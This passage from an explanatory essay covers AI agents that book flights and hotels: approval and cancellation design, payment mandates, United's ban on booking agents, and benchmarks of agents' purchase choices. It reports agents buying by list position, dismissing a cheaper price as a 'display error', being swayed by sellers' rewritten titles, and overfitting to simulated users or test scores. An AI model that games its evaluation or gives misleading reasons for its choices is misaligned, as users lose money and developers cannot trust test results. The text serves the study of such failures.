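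If many users approve whatever they see, the agent's choice of flight matters more than the approval screen. Suppose four in five approve without reading and the rest compare A with C correctly. The average full cost is about $647 if the agent proposes A, but about $595 if it proposes C and shows A as the alternative. A designer therefore shouldn't let the agent propose the cheapest flight and rely on the user to catch mistakes. It also makes sense to ask for approval only before paying, because a user who has just approved nine harmless search steps is unlikely to study the tenth request.

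### Cancelling after the booking

If a booking is free to cancel, the user can decide after the agent has paid. Suppose Harriet is asleep and the room will be gone by morning. If Robbie waits for her approval, it loses the room, and the value is zero. If it books a non-refundable room, the average value is 10. If it books a refundable room at the same price and she checks it before the cancellation deadline, the average value is 18, the same as if it had asked her in advance. If she checks only half the time, the average is 14.

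Free cancellation protects the user from a bad guess at little cost, provided they check the booking in time. If the user ignores the message, an agent that waits for approval buys nothing, but one that relies on cancellation leaves them with whatever it bought. The second agent should therefore send the same information an approval screen would contain, with the cancellation deadline at the top.

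Reserving first and asking for the user's approval afterwards works better for hotels than for flights. Hotels commonly sell rates with free cancellation until a day or two before arrival. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, but only for bookings made at least seven days before departure. The rules therefore don't cover someone who asks on Tuesday for a flight that Friday. EU law gives buyers no general cooling-off period for flights, or for hotel rooms on fixed dates.

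Separate tickets make cancelling harder still. If one of flight A's tickets is refundable and the other isn't, a user who cancels the trip loses the price of the non-refundable ticket. An agent that relies on cancellation has to check the terms of each ticket and treat the trip as refundable only if every ticket is.

### What payment mandates record and check

A *mandate* is a record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. Payment companies want these records because a bank that sees a charge from an agent can't otherwise tell whether the cardholder agreed to it.

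Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as published in September 2025, records the user's consent in digitally signed documents, so any later changes can be detected. When the user is present, they sign a *cart mandate*, which fixes the exact items and price. To let the agent buy later without them, they sign an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a price limit and a time window. The card network and the bank learn from a third document, the *payment mandate*, that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

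Mastercard used its equivalent, Verifiable Intent, in the live flight booking mentioned earlier, which was reported in November 2026. According to The Paypers, the agent, run by Booked AI, paid with a token and never received the card number. Verifiable Intent tied the customer's approval to the transaction, and a mismatch between the two would have stopped the payment. Any further purchase would have needed new approval.

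Either system could prevent much of what went wrong with the eggs if the shop and the card company used it. Fowler had signed nothing, so the agent would have had no mandate to pay. If he had approved $19.68, a charge of $31.43 wouldn't have matched his approval. But the check compares the purchase only with what the user stated.

| What the user authorised | What the agent tries to buy | Result of the check |
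|---|---|---|
| Eggs for $19.68 in total | The same eggs for $31.43 | Blocked |
| Lisbon on Friday, up to $400 | Flight C, $480 | Blocked |
| Lisbon on Friday, up to $400 | Flight A, $300 | Allowed |
| Flight A for $300, approved from a screen showing only the price | Flight A, $300 | Allowed |
| Lisbon on Friday, up to $400, 15 hours at most | Flight A, $300 | Blocked, if the mandate can record hours |

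The second and third rows show that a mandate can fail to prevent a bad booking. For the user who values an hour at $30, the limit blocks the best flight and allows the worst. A better signature or a stricter check wouldn't change this, because the mandate doesn't include the user's preference for a shorter trip. In one of Google's examples for AP2, a user asks for a flight and a hotel in Palm Springs for a weekend, with a total budget of $700. An agent could meet that budget with two overnight connections, and the mandate would still be valid.

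The last row shows that a mandate can protect a stated preference but, like any limit, covers only what someone thought to include.

Flight A might pass even a careful check because it consists of two purchases from two airlines. Each ticket can match its own mandate without either mandate requiring the first flight to arrive in time for the second. The price of the second ticket could also rise after the user approves the first. An agent that sells combined trips should therefore get one approval for the whole journey and confirm both prices before it pays for either.

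Mandates may also make it harder for a user to complain afterwards. The signed record is meant to settle disputes, and it will show that the user authorised a flight to Lisbon for up to $400 and got one for $300. That is fair if the user knew what they were signing, but if the screen left out the nineteen hours, the record is misleading about what they agreed to.

### United's ban on booking agents

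An agent may be barred from buying the ticket even with the user's approval. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would stop unauthorised AI agents from booking its flights, whether on its own website and app or through travel agencies and booking sites. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the airline's new terms require written permission for any fully or partly autonomous software that searches, books or buys there. The rule applies even if a person supervises the agent or approves what it does. Search engines, ordinary browsers and assistive technology are exempt, but agent features built into a browser are not.

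United's passenger contract changed on the same day. According to Travel Noire, it counts reservations that AI agents make, modify or service as improper bookings, which United says it will cancel without notice, though it will honour those from before 11 November. The risk of cancellation is part of the full cost of any United ticket that an agent buys, so the approval screen should mention it.

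United gave two main reasons for blocking AI assistants. Scripps News' *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights* quotes its release as saying that AI assistants can "expose sensitive information" and that their actions may lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of frequent-flyer miles. The airline also said that automated actions could break federal rules, for example at check-in, where passengers have to confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items such as explosives.

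The egg purchase shows that unintended purchases are a real risk, and Fowler ran the agent by sharing his logins, which United warns its customers not to do. But both concerns support a narrower rule than the one United adopted. Check-in comes after booking, so a rule reserving check-in for people would have dealt with the example. The Booked AI agent paid without seeing the card number, after the customer had approved the exact fare. United's terms would bar that agent from its website unless it had written permission, just as they would bar an agent that guesses what the customer wants.

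Critics suspect a commercial motive for United's ban. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, as saying that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary and wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, nearly confirmed the first point when he said at an event in Chicago, "I don't want to create another middleman." Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry partly that AI intermediaries could eventually ask to be paid. It also reports complaints of a double standard, since United has handed customer service work to AI.

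The security concern can be real even if there is also a commercial motive. A more practical complaint is that the wording is broad. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, points out that it could also cover tools that search for flights bookable with miles, which many travellers use without letting any software buy a ticket.

The ban has probably affected few people so far. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Travel Noire cites. Of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, agents ordered 500 food deliveries and booked four rides, according to Uber figures in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

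Other companies have made different choices. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, and Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Delta and American have made some allowances for AI-assisted purchases. United may relent, since Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks* quotes it as saying it will "continue to evaluate how these tools interact with our services".

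United still allows people to plan trips with AI tools that don't access its website or app, as long as a person makes the booking. An agent can therefore find a United fare elsewhere, such as on Google Flights, and send the user to United to pay. The user will see the price and flight times again at checkout and can check that the agent got them right. But United's page won't show the other airlines' flights that the agent rejected, so the agent should show the user the best of those first.

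## Testing what the agent buys

Developers commonly test web agents by counting completed tasks. For example, a tester might ask a booking agent for a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $500, and pass the agent if it buys a ticket that fits. Flights A, B and C all fit, so an agent that always buys the nineteen-hour trip gets the same full score as one that works out which flight the user would want. A $400 limit would make the test misleading, because A would pass and C would fail, as with the payment mandate.

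Even after constraints rule out some options, the agent can still choose among the rest by the stated criterion instead of what the user wants. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for shopping and travel agents because they measure whether the agent finishes the task but not which of the acceptable options it picks. A tester can measure this choice by varying the options many times and working out what affects the agent's picks. A tester who also knows what the user wants can calculate how much the user loses from each pick.

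### What models book when nobody states a preference

PriceBench varies both the hotels on offer and their prices. Kireyev collected profiles of 179 real hotels in New York, from one to five stars and from $45 to $1,650 a night, and built 3,600 tasks from them, half with two hotels and half with three. Each hotel appears as a short text card with ten attributes, including price, neighbourhood, review score and free cancellation. A hotel's price changes at random within its usual range each time it appears, so a model can't treat the price as a fixed attribute of the hotel. Kireyev ran 28 models from eight providers on these tasks, showing each task in two orders.

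PriceBench prompts a model to choose a hotel for a one-night stay in New York. The prompt doesn't include a budget, the purpose of the trip or the traveller's preferences. PriceBench therefore measures the model's defaults, and can't show what the same model would do for someone who typed "cheapest".

Kireyev then fitted a *logit* model, a standard statistical model of choice, to each language model's picks between two hotels:

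P(picks A) = σ(*c* + *f*(price of A) − *f*(price of B) + *γ* · (other attributes of A − other attributes of B))

The function σ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 2 means about 88 percent. *c* measures any tendency to pick the first hotel. Every pair appears in both orders, so this tendency affects *c* but not the other weights. The list *γ* holds one weight for each attribute other than price. For the dollar values below, *f* is a negative weight times the logarithm of the price, so a 10 percent increase lowers the score by the same amount at $100 as at $800.

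Dividing the weight on review score by the weight on price shows how the language model trades one for the other. At $250 a night, the value of one extra point on a ten-point review scale is

(weight on review score ÷ size of the weight on price) × $250

For GPT-5.4, this comes to $107.

Five of the 28 models picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time, whatever it was, so they had no usable trade-off to measure. All five were small models with openly available weights, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. A website could determine nearly everything such a model buys by choosing what to list first.

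The other 23 models differed widely. In the tasks with two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393, though both chose from the same lists. A few models, most clearly GPT-5.4 Nano, favoured slightly more expensive rooms over the cheapest. Eleven of the 23 favoured all five big hotel chains over comparable independent hotels, though this fell to seven once Kireyev allowed for neighbourhood. No traveller had asked for a chain, and a test that only checked whether bookings were completed would not have revealed the bias.

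More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether a model favoured price or quality. The trade-off varied even within one family. GPT-5.4's choices implied that a review point was worth $107, compared with $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A developer who switched to Nano to save on running costs would also change which hotels users got, probably without noticing.

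### Comparing the models with people

Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of a review point ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. All 20 estimates were higher than the figures for people in Kireyev's survey of published research. In that survey, studies of posted hotel prices imply $2 to $22 a point, and studies of actual bookings imply $0 to about $61.

The PriceBench results don't establish that agents overspend on quality, because Kireyev collected no human choices on the same tasks. The published figures aren't directly comparable because market prices depend on supply as well as on what guests want, and people in the booking studies had to search for information that the models were given side by side. The largest values also shouldn't be taken literally. They are rates of exchange at $250 a night, and $1,071 mostly reflects how little price affected Phi-4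 Mini's choices.

The dollar amounts also depend on the format. When Kireyev let Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered, the value of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. The models' ranking was more stable than the amounts, so PriceBench is good evidence that models differ from each other and weaker evidence of how far they differ from people. It also covers only hotels, without tools or conversation.

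*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* comes closer to a fair comparison, because people and agents chose between the same products. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 50 pairs of products in a simulated online shop, and recruited 30 people to make 50 decisions each. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being picked.

| | Cheaper of the two | Higher-rated of the two |
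|---|---|---|
| People | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 | 48.8 |
| o4-mini | 12.4 | 81.2 |

When the two products had the same rating, a lower price added 75.5 points for GPT-5 and 93.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, which comes close to always buying the cheaper product. Most of the models seem to have roughly followed a rule of comparing ratings first, then prices if the ratings were equal.

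A strong reaction to price isn't necessarily a mistake, since the cheaper product may well be the better buy. The effects of price and rating on people were too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 30 participants, so the exact ratio between agents' and people's responses is unreliable. Part of the gap may come from averaging. If some people always choose the cheaper product and others always choose the better one, the average effect of price is small even though each person responds strongly. One model acting for all of them can't reproduce that variety without information about the person it is buying for.

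### Missed discounts and favoured positions

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop called ACES, which shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. Under the standard prompt, the agent must choose a good product for a typical person, with no stated criterion.

In one test, the eight listings were identical except that one cost slightly less. The user doesn't need to tell the agent to buy the cheapest one, because it is at least as good as the others for any buyer.

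| Model | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% |

Sometimes the model missed the price difference. In other cases it saw the difference but explained it away, for example by calling the lower price a display error or saying that it had chosen the "standard" price. These failures show that an agent can fail to buy the cheapest item even when that is plainly right. They have little to do with Goodhart's law, so a test of proxy failure has to distinguish between the two problems.

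In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and labels. All three models they studied in detail favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 bought 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With that model, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales.

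Telling Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. When the prompt also told them to prioritise price, the weight on price roughly tripled for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose almost sixfold for GPT-4.1, but position still affected what they bought. A user who asks for something cheap can therefore get a product the agent chose partly because of its place on the page. Position also had an effect when the agents received the products as a plain text list instead of screenshots.

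Sellers could gain sales from small edits to a title, without changing the product. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's title using only its real features, then ran the same shuffled pages again. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the edits had no clear effect, but one added 23.6 points.

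People respond to position too. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) estimates that moving a hotel from the middle to the top of a list of 26 raises its chance of being booked by an amount equal to about 38 percent of the average chance. Reading a long list takes effort, which gives people a reason to favour the top, but an agent that has read all eight products doesn't have that reason.

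Newer versions have replaced all the models that these two groups tested in 2025, so the groups' percentages are a poor guide to agents on sale now. The kinds of failure they found may persist in newer models. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports the same broad patterns and names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, but gives no figures.

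Two papers suggest that the size of the position effect depends on the model and its reasoning effort. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) had twelve models choose among five invented hotels with randomised attributes. The first place on the list was worth only about $12 a night on average, but one model's preference for it was around ten times as strong as the average. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with field data on people and found that position affected the final choice mostly when the models used little reasoning effort. A developer should therefore test the agent at the settings customers will get.

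### What "cheap" does to the choice

The results so far don't show how an agent interprets a word like "cheap". Cherep and colleagues tested something close to this by telling six of their models, "The user is on a tight budget." When a user profile stated a preference like this, it dominated the models' decisions, even when following it meant giving up a lot on everything else.

This hint that money is tight appeared in the earlier list of readings, where it was compatible with buying either A or B. An agent that treats the hint as a strict objective will buy A every time. Nobody mentioned the lowest price, so the agent would have created that proxy itself.

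Kireyev found the opposite with slightly different wording. When told to book for a "value-conscious" client, all six models in that test gave more weight to quality relative to price. For Google's Gemma2 9B, the value of a review point rose from $70 to $215. "Value-conscious" can mean either thrifty or keen on quality for the money, so this isn't clearly an error. But a developer who added the phrase to make an agent more frugal would have made it less frugal, and couldn't have discovered this by reading the prompt.

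### A regret test for the Lisbon booking

A test for proxy failure has to compare the booking with what a user wants, and PriceBench doesn't include a user. The tester can invent users, each with a hidden profile. A full profile would cover bags, deadlines and attitudes to separate tickets, but for the three flights to Lisbon it only needs to include how much the user values an hour. The agent doesn't see the profile, but it may ask questions, which a simulated user answers from the profile.

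After each booking, the tester uses the profile to calculate the user's regret. Regret is already the usual score for pricing software. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), which tests agents as sellers, reports that the standard method is to compare the software's choice with the best choice in hindsight.

In the table, 30 percent of users value an hour at $5, 30 percent at $12 and 40 percent at $30, the same three values as earlier.

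| Agent | Bookings completed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always buys A | 100% | $94.60 |
| Buys the first flight on a shuffled list | 100% | $55.33 |
| Always buys B | 100% | $42.00 |
| Always buys C | 100% | $29.40 |
| Asks whether $180 is worth paying to save twelve hours and avoid separate tickets, then buys A or C | 100% | $5.40 |

These agents all score the same on completion, but their regret differs by a factor of more than seventeen. Answering the question also takes about 29 cents' worth of the user's time, which the tester should add to the last score so that agents can't win by asking many questions.

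Shuffling the list lets the tester distinguish an agent that always takes the first flight from one that sorts by price, which needs a different repair. If the tester leaves the list sorted by price, both agents always buy A. On a shuffled list, the agent that sorts by price still buys A, while the one that takes the first flight buys each flight a third of the time and does better.

The tester then gives the agent the same list with three different requests: "a flight to Lisbon", "a cheap flight to Lisbon" and "the cheapest flight to Lisbon". Comparing the agent's choices shows how "cheap" and "cheapest" affect what it buys.

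| No criterion | "Cheap" | "Cheapest" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | The agent sorts by price whatever the user says |
| C | C | C | The agent ignores the word |
| C | A | A | Any mention of price works like a switch |
| C | B | A | The agent gives price more weight as the wording gets stronger |

The choices alone can't show that the last pattern is right, even though it looks the most sensible, because that depends on who types "cheapest". Earlier, the word shifted the probabilities to about 63, 36 and 1 percent if the user had been picturing flights like A. That mix of users reverses the ranking of the agents. An agent that always buys A now has a mean regret of under $11, and one that always buys C has a mean regret of about $57.

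A single average therefore isn't enough, and the tester should report regret for each kind of user. Always buying C looks good in the table above, but it costs every user with *v* = $5 an extra $80. To choose the right mix for each wording, the developer would need to ask people who have just typed the request what they would give up to save money.

It is also better to run every agent on every profile than to draw users at random. An agent that always buys B and one that always buys C differ by $12.60 on average, but for a single user the difference is between $18 and $90, in either direction. It would take more than a hundred randomly drawn users for the average difference to be twice its standard error, and a test of ten bookings could easily rank the wrong agent first.

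The lists also need to vary. On the list of three flights, an agent could do well just by avoiding the cheapest option. The list of four nonstops exposes this shortcut, because the second cheapest costs every user $80 more and is no better. The tester can add a list of identical flights with a small discount on one, as in ACES, and a list in which one airline has rewritten its description. The rewritten description shouldn't change which flight the agent books.

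When regret is high, the developer needs to know which preference the agent missed. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) offers a useful way to find out. In its 662 shopping tasks, some requirements are in the request, some are in a stored profile that the agent has to look up, and the agent learns others only by asking. The scoring records where each missed requirement came from, which matters because an agent that overlooks a stored profile needs a different fix from one that doesn't ask. The best of seven models completed 57.1 percent of the tasks, and the models met hidden requirements less often than visible ones.

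The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for this record. Baig and colleagues compared the reasons models gave with the attributes that had changed their choices. The two were related, but list position affected the choices without appearing in the explanations, and the models cited hotel brands far more than the brands' tiny influence justified.

### When the test becomes the target

Mean regret is also a proxy, in this case for how well the agent serves real users. It can fail in the same way once a developer trains an agent to improve it or picks the version with the best score. *Shopping Companion* (2026) presents both a benchmark for shopping agents and a method for training them. Its training method rewards each search according to how many results match the user's true preferences, which are available only because someone wrote them down for a simulated user.

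Simulated users are the most obvious weakness. If they always answer the $180 question correctly, an agent trained on them learns to buy A after every "no" and C after every "yes", and its mean regret in the test is $5.40. If real users answer wrongly one time in five, the same agent's mean regret is about $28, hardly better than buying C without asking. Adding careless answers to the simulation would expose the problem and teach the agent the safer rule from earlier, to buy B after a "no".

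Simulated users can also be unrealistic in less predictable ways, like the evasive travellers in UserBench. In the shopping half of *ACCORD*, a language model judges whether a purchase satisfies each preference, so an agent could also raise its score by buying products whose descriptions the model rates highly, whether or not they suit the user. Ordinary code can score price, travel time and ticket type directly from the booking, which leaves the agent much less to exploit.

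If every user profile in the test values an hour at $5, $12 or $30, an agent can learn those three values and how common each one is without getting any better at finding out what a new person wants. To prevent this, the tester can draw new values and new flight lists for each round, and keep some profiles from anyone who trains the agent. If the agent's score rises a lot on the familiar profiles but not on the unseen ones, it has learned the familiar profiles rather than how to find out what a user wants.

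Using a fixed profile also means assuming that the user had a settled preference before the conversation began. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit them. A user's view on separate tickets may depend on how the agent explains the risk, and scoring against a profile written in advance would treat one of the possible answers as wrong.

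Secrecy also doesn't help with anything the profile leaves out, such as arrival time in this example. The best check is to show real travellers the agent's choice beside the other flights and ask which they would have bought. If they often reject a flight that the test scored at zero regret, the profile is missing something. The check doesn't need many travellers, because it tests the measure and doesn't have to rank every agent.

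Choosing the version with the best score out of many also makes that version look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions, each with a true mean regret of $30, and each measurement has a standard error of $5. The version that scores best will appear, on average, to have a regret of about $21. Testing it again on users who played no part in the selection removes this bias. Fixing the scoring formula before seeing any results, as Baig and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan, also prevents anyone from picking the formula that makes their preferred version look best.

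A sound test result may not last. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* points out that the usual comparison with fixed alternatives is no longer valid when the surroundings adapt to the agent's past behaviour. Airlines might adapt by moving charges or rewriting descriptions once many agents buy in the same way. The model behind the agent can also change. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that a slight preference for the bottom row had become a clear preference for the top one, and one fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points. The products and the prompt were the same, so a developer who hadn't rerun the test would have had no warning.
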